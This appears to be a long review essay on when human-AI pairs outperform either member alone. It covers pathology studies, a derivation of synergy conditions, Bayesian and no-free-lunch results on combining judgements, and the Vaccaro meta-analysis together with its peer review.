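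The merger's advantage also depended on the AI being weak at the time. By the end of the same competition, the team had improved the AI, mainly by correcting for differences in how slides are stained. It then scored 0.994 alone, which left almost no room for a pathologist to raise the score.

Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018) did test pathologists with AI advice on this task, in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*. Six pathologists read 70 slides twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI that outlined suspicious areas. With the outlines, they were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone, which is synergy in the strict sense. They found 91% of the small tumours (over 0.2 and up to 2 millimetres), compared with 83% unaided, and spent about one minute on each of those slides instead of two. The study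 had only six readers, and its authors all worked for Google's parent company and had built the tool, but the paper would still have served the review much better. It was published within the review's dates but is not among the 47.

It also describes individual actions, which an affordance account needs. The AI wrongly outlined something on eight of the 24 healthy slides, and the pathologists dismissed every one of these false alarms. They also dismissed a correct outline on one slide with a larger tumour. Two of the six pathologists had found that tumour without the AI, but none reported it with the AI.

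### Predictions that could fail

So far, this framework has been used only to sort studies, and a framework that fits any study cannot be proved wrong. Bao and colleagues do not state hypotheses, but several follow from what they write.

| Prediction | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Synergy grows with the uncertainty of the task | The pair's lead over its better member stays the same or shrinks as tasks become more uncertain |
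| With the same tool, people who question and check the advice decide better | Those who check are no more accurate than those who do not |
| Trust and transparency improve decisions | Trust or understanding rises and accuracy does not |
| Feedback improves later decisions | People who learn the results use the next advice no better |

The first claim is that T − max(P, A), the accuracy of the pair minus that of its better member, should increase with uncertainty. The lymph-node studies give it some support. Steiner and colleagues asked pathologists to score how obvious each diagnosis was, from 0 to 100. Without AI, large tumours averaged 90 and small ones 63, and the AI made the pathologists significantly more accurate only on the small ones. Healthy slides were nearly as hard, at 68, but accuracy on them did not improve because the pathologists had raised only one false alarm without the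 AI. Uncertainty alone was not enough because advice can only correct errors that people would otherwise make.

*Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection* describes a test of AI assistance on uncertain cases. Four pathologists had disagreed about 48 images. Three of them reread these images with AI assistance and changed 42% of their earlier labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their scores rose from about 0.95 or 0.96 to between 0.98 and 0.99, while the AI alone had scored 0.90 on the full set of images. The pathologists did not reread the easy images with AI, so the gain on uncertain cases cannot be compared with a gain on easy ones. A second look without AI might also have corrected some of the errors.

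When Vaccaro and colleagues compared hotel reviews with bird images, synergy appeared only on the bird images, the task people found easier. This contradicts the prediction if uncertainty means how often people err without help. The prediction might hold under another definition, such as how accurate even the best judge could be with the available information, but a fair test requires choosing the definition before seeing the results.

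On the third prediction, Bao and colleagues concede that researchers have not rigorously studied how trust and the other outcomes affect the final decision, and they ask for studies that follow people over time. Greater trust can make decisions worse. Suppose the personnel officer alone would choose correctly 75% of the time and the AI 70%. If a persuasive explanation leads her to trust the AI more and accept every recommendation, her accuracy falls to 70%.

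They also leave most of the study of over-reliance to future research, mentioning it briefly as one of several negative perceptions and again as a risk to investigate. They say there should be a feedback loop because the theory includes one, but recommend that others examine it. This is a large part of the theory to postpone, since people could learn from feedback which advice to reject.

The authors also acknowledge that their search terms may have narrowed the sample, and that AI was changing so fast that a similar review would be needed within two years. The only text chatbot in their table, from a 2019 study, answered questions about university enrolment. *In the Shadow of Judgment*, a later survey by other researchers, covers 1,493 articles on human–AI decision-making from 2016 to 2024, about thirty times as many as the earlier review.

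## When can a person and an AI together be more accurate than either alone?

Campagner and colleagues, who reanalysed the knee MRI experiment, derive an exact condition for synergy. The derivation uses only the reliance pattern of each decision and needs no assumptions about how people reason or how the AI works. Neither affordance actualization theory nor the framework that Bao, Gong and Yang built on it includes a condition for when synergy will occur.

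### Deriving the condition

There are eight possible patterns.

| Pattern | What happened |
|---|---|
| 000 | The person and the AI were both wrong, and so was the final decision |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right |
| 010 | The person rejected right advice and stayed wrong |
| 011 | The person accepted right advice and corrected a mistake |
| 100 | The person accepted wrong advice and gave up a right answer |
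| 101 | The person rejected wrong advice and kept a right answer |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision |

Let p₁₀₁ be the share of all decisions that have the pattern 101, and so on for the other patterns. The person's accuracy before seeing any advice, P, is the sum of the four shares whose first digit is 1. The AI's accuracy, A, is the sum of those whose middle digit is 1, and the accuracy of the final decisions, T, is the sum of those whose last digit is 1:

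P = p₁₀₀ + p₁₀₁ + p₁₁₀ + p₁₁₁

A = p₀₁₀ + p₀₁₁ + p₁₁₀ + p₁₁₁

T = p₀₀₁ + p₀₁₁ + p₁₀₁ + p₁₁₁

T and A both contain p₀₁₁ and p₁₁₁, which cancel when one subtracts A from T. Likewise, p₁₀₁ and p₁₁₁ cancel when one subtracts P from T. This leaves:

T − A = (p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₀) − (p₁₁₀ − p₀₀₁)

T − P = (p₀₁₁ − p₁₀₀) − (p₁₁₀ − p₀₀₁)

Synergy means that both results are above zero, which happens exactly when p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₀ and p₀₁₁ − p₁₀₀ are both greater than p₁₁₀ − p₀₀₁.

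The knee radiologists' results provide a check. They had 202 decisions with the pattern 101 and 238 with 010, a difference of −36. They also had 11 with 110 and 1 with 001, a difference of 10. Subtracting 10 from −36 gives −46, which matches the 46 fewer correct diagnoses they made than the AI alone. They had 46 decisions with 011 and 21 with 100, so the same steps give 46 − 21 − 10 = 15, their small gain over working without advice.

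The difference p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₀ concerns decisions in which the person overruled the AI. If it is positive, the AI was wrong more often than right in those decisions, which Campagner and colleagues call human correction. The difference p₀₁₁ − p₁₀₀ concerns decisions in which the person gave way to the AI. If it is positive, the person had been wrong more often than right in those decisions, which they call algorithmic correction.

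The remaining difference, p₁₁₀ − p₀₀₁, covers the unusual cases in which the person and the AI agreed but the final decision went against both. The orthopaedists who read spinal X-rays abandoned a shared right answer 16 times and a shared wrong one 10 times. They still achieved synergy because their corrections outweighed the loss.

If people never overturn an agreement, p₁₁₀ and p₀₀₁ are both zero, and synergy requires only human correction and algorithmic correction. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, human correction alone is enough. To see why, subtract the expression for P from the one for A and rearrange:

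p₀₁₁ − p₁₀₀ = (p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₀) + (A − P)

If the AI is more accurate than the person, A − P is positive. If human correction also holds, meaning that the pair outperforms the AI, both terms on the right-hand side are positive. Algorithmic correction must then hold too, meaning that the pair also outperforms the person. Synergy therefore depends on whether the person is right more than half the time when overruling the AI. If the person is more accurate, synergy depends on whether the AI is right more than half the time when the person gives way to it.

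These interpretations fit yes-or-no decisions, where one side must be right if the two disagree. When there are more possible answers, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and comparing these may lead the person to the right one. The arithmetic still holds, but the pattern 001 no longer implies that anyone overturned an agreement. The condition identifies which kinds of decision to count when a pair falls short, but it does not predict whether people will meet it.

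### An example with 100 scans

Suppose a doctor and an AI judge the same 100 scans. Both are right on 70, only the doctor is right on 10, only the AI is right on 15, and neither is right on 5. The doctor alone is therefore right on 80 scans, and the AI alone is right on 85.

If the doctor never overturns an agreement, her final score depends on how she handles the 25 disagreements. If she always knew whom to believe, she would score 95, the maximum. She needs at least 86 for synergy.

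| How the doctor uses the advice | Own right answers kept (of 10) | Right advice accepted (of 15) | Times she overrules the AI | Times she is right to overrule it | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells good advice from bad fairly well | 8 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 87 |
| Relies too much on herself | 8 | 6 | 17 | 8 | 84 |
| Relies too much on the AI | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 84 |
| Always accepts | 0 | 15 | 0 | – | 85 |
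| Never accepts | 10 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 80 |

A doctor who keeps 8 of her own right answers and accepts 9 pieces of right advice scores 70 + 8 + 9 = 87. She is right in 8 of the 14 cases where she overrules the AI, so human correction holds and the pair achieves synergy. If she keeps the same 8 but accepts only 6 pieces of right advice, she scores 84, one fewer than the AI alone.

A doctor who accepts right advice 13 times but keeps her own right answer only once also scores 84. She wrongly follows the AI 9 times and wrongly rejects it twice, while the doctor who relies too much on herself wrongly follows it twice and wrongly rejects it 9 times. A manager who saw only their scores could not tell them apart. Training both to trust the AI more would help the doctor who rejects it too often but harm the one who follows it too often.

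Changing how much the doctor trusts the AI overall cannot produce synergy. Suppose that, when they disagree, she accepts a share q of the AI's advice, regardless of whether it is right. On average she keeps 10(1 − q) of her own right answers and accepts 15q pieces of right advice, so her expected score is 80 + 5q. This rises from 80 at q = 0 to 85 at q = 1, which is what the AI scores alone. To exceed 85, she must accept a larger share of the right advice than of the wrong advice.

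Appropriate reliance, as Campagner and colleagues formalise it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for synergy. It requires a person to accept right advice more often than they reject it, and to reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. A doctor who accepts 8 of the 15 pieces of right advice and keeps 6 of her own 10 right answers when the advice is wrong meets both requirements, but her score of 84 is too low for synergy. Another who accepts only 7 of the 15 but keeps all 10 fails the first requirement, yet scores 87, which is high enough.

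### Where the possible gain comes from

The highest score the doctor and the AI could reach together depends on how many scans they both get wrong. If their individual scores stay at 80 and 85, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 15.

| Scans that both get wrong | Only the doctor right | Only the AI right | Ceiling | Possible gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
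| 3 (unrelated errors) | 12 | 17 | 97 | 12 |
| 5 (the example above) | 10 | 15 | 95 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 85 | 0 |

When both are wrong on 15 scans, the AI fails only where the doctor fails too, so she has nothing to correct.

Making the AI more accurate does not always raise the ceiling. Suppose its developers improve it from 85 right answers to 90. If the five new right answers are on scans that neither the doctor nor the AI got right before, the ceiling rises to 100 and the possible gain remains 10. If they are on scans that the doctor already got right, the ceiling stays at 95 and the possible gain falls to 5.

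Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give two reasons why people and AIs make different errors. The first is that they have different information. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while an AI may have learned from far more scans than she will ever see. The second is that they differ in how well they can process the same information. An AI can detect tiny variations in an image, while a person can often learn a new task from a few examples.

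Hemmer and colleagues also divide the possible gain into two parts. In the example with 100 scans, the AI makes 15 errors. The doctor alone would get 10 of these right, so the pair could avoid them by choosing the better answer each time. They call this inherent potential. The other 5 errors are collaborative potential, because avoiding them would take an answer that neither gave alone. Their example is a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. If each had what the other was missing, together they might reach the right diagnosis, a benign tumour.

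Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of giving people information that an AI lacks by asking 101 people to estimate the prices of 15 houses. Both the participants and the AI had each house's location, size and number of rooms. About half the participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. Everyone made an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final estimate. The table shows the average errors.

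| | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Together | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The pair was clearly more accurate than the AI when the photograph was included, even though people alone were much less accurate. Without it, the pair's lead over the AI was small and could easily have been due to chance. The photograph increased the inherent potential from about $43,000 to $62,000 per house, and people also used a larger share of that potential, 45% compared with 34%.

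A second experiment tested whether it helps for the person and the AI to have different abilities. The researchers trained two AI systems to name the object in a distorted photograph, one of them specifically to do well on images that people find hard. They chose 15 images on which each system made four errors (26.7%), though not the same four. The 144 participants were wrong about 30% of the time alone, 24.7% of the time with the ordinary AI, and 14.6% of the time with the specially trained one.

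When the specially trained AI was wrong and people had initially been right, they kept their answer 89% of the time, probably because the AI's errors were on images that people find easy, where a wrong label is obvious. The experiment is good evidence that equally accurate AIs can produce very different results, but the researchers selected the images to make the two systems equally accurate. On the full set of test images, the specially trained AI was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%.

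*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how similar people's and AI systems' judgements are. The researchers collected nearly 29,000 judgements of distorted photographs from 145 people and ran five neural networks on the same images. The underlying scores for the possible labels had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

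Participants in this study saw no advice. The researchers combined the answers with a statistical model and tested whether a person paired with a network was more accurate than either a pair of people or a pair of networks. This standard is harder to meet than synergy, because adding a second person or network also improves accuracy. The mixed pair met it only when the person and the network were about equally accurate, and the correlation between them limited how much their accuracy could differ.

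Information about confidence also made the merged answers more accurate. On the most distorted images, they were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the chosen labels, and 74.8% of the time when it also used both sides' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes with each kind of object.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proposes that if a person and an AI are both 80% accurate, no rule based on their confidence can produce synergy once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.8. The exact figures are doubtful because they are inconsistent. The paper states that this threshold falls as accuracy rises, so it should be above 0.8 for two radiologists who are 75% accurate. Yet its worked example treats a correlation of 0.8 as probably too high for them to achieve synergy.

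### Errors that vary from case to case

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) presents a model in which cases fall into types, and on each type the pair's average error lies between the person's and the AI's. The pair can still outperform both overall by leaning towards the better one on each type. The table shows the paper's three scenarios, each with two equally common types of case and an average error of 0.75 for the person and 0.50 for the AI.

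| Scenario | Person's error on types 1 and 2 | AI's error on types 1 and 2 | Pair's error on types 1 and 2 | Pair's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans on the worse one | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.94 and 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Leans on the better one | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.51 and 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Leans on the better one, with larger differences | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.44 and 0.46 | 0.45 |

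The pairs that rely more on the better member give it three-quarters of the weight. That is enough for synergy when the person and the AI differ a lot, but not when they differ moderately, because with larger differences a pair can be less accurate in judging whom to believe and still achieve synergy.

Synergy can also create a fairness problem. In the scenario with synergy, the pair's average error on type 2 is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the person alone. If the types were groups of patients, the pair would be better on average, but the type 2 patients would have been better off without the AI.

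*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves a related limit for yes-or-no questions. If a rule's combined probability always lies between the person's and the AI's, the rule cannot do better than picking whichever of the two is closer to the correct answer in each case. Synergy is still possible, because the pair only has to outperform whichever is better overall. In the example with 100 scans, picking perfectly would get 95 right, and synergy requires only 86.

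A rule can avoid this limit by giving a probability higher or lower than both estimates. Suppose that half of all patients have a condition, and that a doctor and an AI each estimate an 80% chance that a particular patient has it. The correct combined probability is 94% if they used entirely separate evidence, but still 80% if they used the same evidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study what happens when people misjudge this overlap. In their example, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who do not. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two flags based on separate evidence, it is 83%.

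Now suppose the AI only repeats what the doctor has already concluded from the same test. Its flag adds no information, so the probability of disease remains 6.5%. A doctor who took the flag as independent confirmation would wrongly put the probability at 83%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect.

An ideal decision-maker would know exactly how the AI's advice relates to the truth and to her own information. Advice could never make her decisions worse on average, because she could always ignore it. Real people lack this knowledge, so Amin and colleagues divide the effect of advice into two parts:

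benefit of advice = value of its new information − cost of using it badly

If AI advice causes more errors than it prevents, people do worse with it than without it. How much the advice helps depends on what the person already knows, so an AI that scores well alone may add little for an expert who uses the same evidence.

Amin and colleagues model the estimation of a quantity to work out when each outcome occurs. They measure information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The precision of general background knowledge is b, that of the person's own information is h, and that of the AI's information is a. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the AI uses ten equally useful pieces of evidence and the person already has six, λ is 0.6.

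The average squared error is 1/(b + h) for the person alone and 1/(b + a) for the AI alone. For a person who treats the advice as independent, it is

1/S + 2λa/S², where S = b + h + a

If the evidence were separate, the error would be 1/S. The other term is the error that overlap adds. The table shows the results for b = h = 1 and λ = 0.6.

| Precision of the AI's information (a) | Person alone | AI alone | Together, with ideal use | Together, ignoring the overlap |
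|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.492 | 0.504 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.433 |

With the weak AI, a person who ignores the overlap does slightly worse than with no advice. When the AI is as good as the person, the pair achieves synergy despite the double counting. With the strongest AI, the person still benefits from advice, but the AI would do better alone. Ideal use of the advice gives the lowest error in every case, although it is only barely more accurate than the strongest AI alone.

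In this model, advice always helps if less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. With more overlap, it helps only if a is greater than (b + h)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 for the values in the table. Once a passes about 1.2, the AI does better alone, so there is no synergy. These two limits on a move closer together as overlap increases, and synergy becomes impossible when λ reaches 1/2 + h/(2(b + h)), which is 0.75 here.

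Amin and colleagues conclude that, as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person unless people learn to use it better. This follows from their assumptions that people keep making the same mistake and that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves. They argue that the overlap stays constant because a better AI draws more evidence from the same pool, but new sensors or new kinds of data could change it. They have not yet measured overlap in any real task. They also model only one kind of misuse, whereas the doctor who relies too much on herself has the opposite problem of giving advice too little weight.

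### Why no simple rule guarantees a gain

A hospital might hope to avoid such mistakes by combining the two opinions with a fixed rule, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that rules of this kind cannot guarantee even a standard much lower than synergy.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions where each side gives a probability. It assumes that both sides are calibrated, which means, for example, that exactly 80% of the patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% probability are ill. A rule receives only these probabilities and returns yes or no. Peng and colleagues call it reliable if, for every possible population of patients, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate side. They prove that any reliable rule must always follow the same side, with an exception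 when the other side is completely certain. (It may also break ties in a fixed way when the side it follows gives exactly 50%.)

Their proof constructs a population in which any other rule fails. Here is an invented example, built by their method, with 32 patients.

| Patients | Ill? | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Answer of the more confident side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 80% | 25% | ill (wrong) |
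| 12 | yes | 80% | 100% | ill |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 25% | ill |
| 3 | no | 25% | 80% | ill (wrong) |
| 12 | yes | 100% | 80% | ill |
| 1 | yes | 25% | 100% | ill |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives 15 patients an 80% probability of being ill, and 12 of them are. The doctor gives another 4 patients a 25% probability, and 1 of them is ill. The same is true of the AI. If each answers "ill" whenever its probability is above 50%, each is right for 28 of the 32 patients. Following whichever is more confident gives the right answer for only 26, as does averaging their probabilities.

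The rule fails because calibration describes each side separately. Of the patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of being ill, 80% are ill on average, but none of those to whom the AI gives 25% are. Only complete certainty avoids this problem. If a calibrated doctor gives patients a 100% chance, they are all ill, whatever the AI predicts. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one side decide and the other overrule it only when the mistake is obvious.

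The theorem leaves open several other routes to synergy, such as learning from past cases. A hospital with enough records of patients like those in the example would find that the patient was always healthy when one side gave 80% and the other gave 25%. A rule that used this fact would be right about all 32 patients.

A simple majority vote can also improve accuracy when errors are independent. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time. But a doctor's errors and an AI's may be related, especially if both use the same scan.

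A doctor can also use information that the two probabilities leave out, such as what she notices on a second look at the scan. Campagner and colleagues allow for this by letting the final decision depend on the situation as well as the two judgements. The theorem covers rules that use a separate probability for every case, so their description of it as covering rules that use only each side's overall accuracy is too narrow.

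The theorem shows only that averaging fails in at least one possible population, and such populations may be rare in practice. The result also depends on measuring accuracy by counting right and wrong answers. If accuracy is measured by the squared error of the probabilities, the average is never less accurate than the less accurate of the person and the AI. Peng and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to questions with more than two answers.

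An AI can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. If it is right on 80% of scans and gives 80% confidence every time, a doctor can't use that confidence to tell which scans it got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that in some of its datasets, the AI's confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that merging a person's answer with an AI's probabilities can also produce results that are no longer calibrated to everything the person knew.

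### When nobody knows how good the AI is

People can learn from past cases only if they know the outcomes, which they may not when an AI system is new or the task is unusual. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone without known outcomes can use an AI's predictions and be sure of doing better than they would alone. This would guarantee human augmentation but not synergy, which also requires doing better than the AI alone.

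In one model, a person can compare the AI's predictions with her own, but she knows only that the AI's predictions follow the truth at least to a certain degree. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, a cautious rule is guaranteed to reduce squared error. She starts with her own prediction and adjusts it slightly when the AI's prediction differs from what she would expect given her own.

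If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when

γ < δ × V

γ is the largest covariance that the two sets of errors might have, and δ is the smallest covariance that the AI's predictions might have with the truth. V is the share of the variation in the person's predictions that is error. More accurate people have a smaller V, so the condition is harder for them to meet.

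Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of OpenAI's language model GPT-5. On a benchmark of forecasting questions, the correlation between the human and GPT-5 errors was 0.96. Some correlation is unavoidable here, since every forecaster misses in the same direction when something that looked likely does not happen. When people and GPT-5 predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22.

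The researchers then tried prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's, such as asking it to look for factors that others might have missed. The correlation became negative only when they asked the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments. It fell to −0.34, and the cautious rule reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of people's predictions alone. With the ordinary prompt the reduction was about 3%, even though the model's own predictions were more accurate than with the contrarian prompt.

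## What do experiments find on average, and do they test people fairly?

When a person and an AI make mistakes on different cases, each could correct the other, but the person has to judge whose answer to believe. To find out how well people do this, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pairs did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Other researchers have since asked whether such experiments give participants a fair chance.

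### Which experiments counted

Vaccaro and colleagues registered their plan in advance and searched three research databases in July 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria. Each paper had to describe an original experiment in which people and an AI worked on a task together, and report how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. It also had to give the number of participants and how much their scores varied, or enough information to work this out.

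Requiring all three scores excludes a lot of research. Many studies compare people with and without a tool but never report how the tool performs alone, so they can't show whether the pair achieved synergy. The requirement also excludes tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help.

In the hotel-review task, one of the experiments that qualified, participants saw the AI's classification of each review and, in some conditions, a description of how accurate the AI was on reviews of that type. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone.

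Other experiments measured errors or the quality of a text instead of accuracy. To put them all on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (pair's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for small samples. For human augmentation, the baseline is the person alone. For synergy, it is the person or the AI, whichever did better on average. If the standard deviation in the hotel-review task had been 10 percentage points, g would have been 1.4 for augmentation and −0.4 for synergy. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

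The value of g depends on how much scores vary. If the participants' scores had varied half as much, the same four-point shortfall would have given a g of −0.8. The pooled figures therefore can't be converted back into percentage points.

Many experiments tested several versions of a tool or used several measures, so the 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes (g). The statistical model took into account that effect sizes from the same experiment are related.

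### Better than people alone, worse than the better member

| The pair compared with | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person alone (human augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, the pair's performance fell between that of its two members, closer to that of the better one. The shortfall relative to the better member is small but does not depend on any single paper. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out one paper at a time, the average for synergy stayed between −0.28 and −0.19.

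The figure for augmentation may be too high. Researchers may be more likely to publish an experiment if the AI helped people, and two statistical tests showed signs of this bias. Vaccaro and colleagues did not adjust for it because the available methods can correct too much. The same tests showed no sign of bias in the results for synergy, and a preference for publishing successes would only have raised that average.

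The results also vary very widely around the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 1.19, so the standard deviation is about 1.1, nearly five times the average shortfall. Among the 315 effect sizes that measured accuracy in decision tasks, 140 (44%) were above zero. A manager who knows only the average would therefore have little idea whether a particular tool will produce synergy.

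### How the choice of task shapes the average

Some of the variation follows a pattern.

| Group | Effect sizes | Pooled g for synergy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
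| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
| Published in 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

Results differed most by whether the person or the AI was better alone. Pairs usually achieved synergy when the person was better and fell short of it when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the bird task, where people alone beat the AI, participants apparently knew when to ignore it. In the hotel-review task, people alone did little better than guessing, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

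The result for people who outperformed the AI is encouraging, because accepting a weaker AI's advice at random would have made them less accurate. Augmentation is much weaker evidence of good judgement, because a person working with a more accurate AI can improve just by accepting some of its advice at random.

The overall average of −0.23 partly reflects which tasks and AI systems researchers chose. The AI was better alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons, or about two-thirds. If the two groups had been the same size, a simple average of their results would have been −0.04, or almost no shortfall.

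Creation tasks, such as writing a summary or translating code, call for an open-ended response. Their average effect was above zero, but the confidence interval included zero and there were only 34 effect sizes. The difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person had to choose between the two answers.

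That explanation suggests dividing the work in advance, which only three of the experiments did. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI labelled the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people labelled the rest. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote from scratch (5.8). The pooled figure for the three experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too uncertain to show whether dividing the work helps.

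The results also improved over time. Researchers may have become better at designing for synergy, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, or they may have moved to tasks that suited people better. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its advice made a significant difference on average.

### What the referees objected to

Nature Human Behaviour published the referees' reports and the replies to them in its *Peer Review Information*. One referee argued that measuring average performance overlooks the main reason for keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, which is to catch rare but disastrous errors. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 diagnoses, two of them fatal. A doctor working with it might make 15 mistakes but prevent both deaths. The pair is less accurate than the AI, so it doesn't count as synergy, but most hospitals would prefer it to the AI alone.

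Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and added a passage recommending measures that weigh errors by how serious their consequences are. They did not recalculate their results with such measures, and many of the experiments had reported only overall accuracy. The objection therefore still applies to the published averages, but it doesn't establish that people catch the rare, serious errors. Testing that would require experiments with enough of these errors to measure how often people catch them.

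The same referee doubted that synergy should be expected, since either the person or the AI usually dominates a task. Vaccaro and colleagues replied by listing five papers that had found it. Their reply is supported by the fact that 44% of the results in decision tasks were positive, though many of these could be small or due to chance. The referee also expected synergy to become rarer as AI improves, because researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that AI might overtake people on more tasks but thought there would still be a case for people and AI working together.

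Other comments changed the paper itself. The first version covered only 25 papers and included the authors' own experiments, in which people wrote web pages with help from GPT-3, an early large language model. A second referee found the experiments less convincing than the review. The authors then dropped the experiments and expanded the review to 74 papers. The same referee objected to calling any improvement over the person alone "weak synergy", because the term would apply equally to someone using Google or Word. The authors renamed it "human augmentation".

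### Who takes part, and in what tasks

How informative an average is depends on the experiments behind it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the designs of experiments in this field, mostly from computing conferences between 2018 and 2021. It found that researchers often chose tasks because a dataset was available. Many experiments asked participants to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, for which popular American datasets exist. Despite public concern about AI in hiring, few experiments studied it, because there was little data. Several asked participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, an outdated threshold from another popular dataset.

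Many of these tasks call for expertise, but experts seldom took part. Members of the public often stood in for judges or doctors. Some researchers invented tasks that need no expertise, such as choosing medicines for aliens. More studies used simple statistical models than deep learning, and some used no AI, with researchers writing the supposed AI advice themselves.

In the pooled results, average synergy was −0.23 for experts and non-experts alike, so the use of lay participants does not obviously explain the shortfall. The average varied more by type of AI, from −0.59 with simple models to −0.02 with deep learning. But these two groups also differed in other ways, such as the kind of data people had to judge, so better technology may not be the cause.

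Lai and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of task. In some, the AI learns to imitate a human ability, such as recognising an object in a picture. In others, it looks for patterns people may not know about, such as signs that a review is fake or that a borrower will default. They considered the first kind a poor choice for experiments because people are less likely to need help with it. Yet naming birds in photographs, which is close to the first kind, produced synergy, while spotting fake reviews did not. People have more room to improve on tasks they do poorly, but they are less able to notice the AI's mistakes on those tasks.

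### Could participants learn when to trust the AI?

In most of the experiments, participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked all 74 papers for features that help people learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after each decision). Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

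Without feedback, a participant can see that the AI disagrees with her but not which of them tends to be right. She may be unable to discover, for example, that the AI is reliable on short reviews and unreliable on long ones. Most experimenters left out the step in affordance actualization theory in which people see what their actions have produced and adjust.

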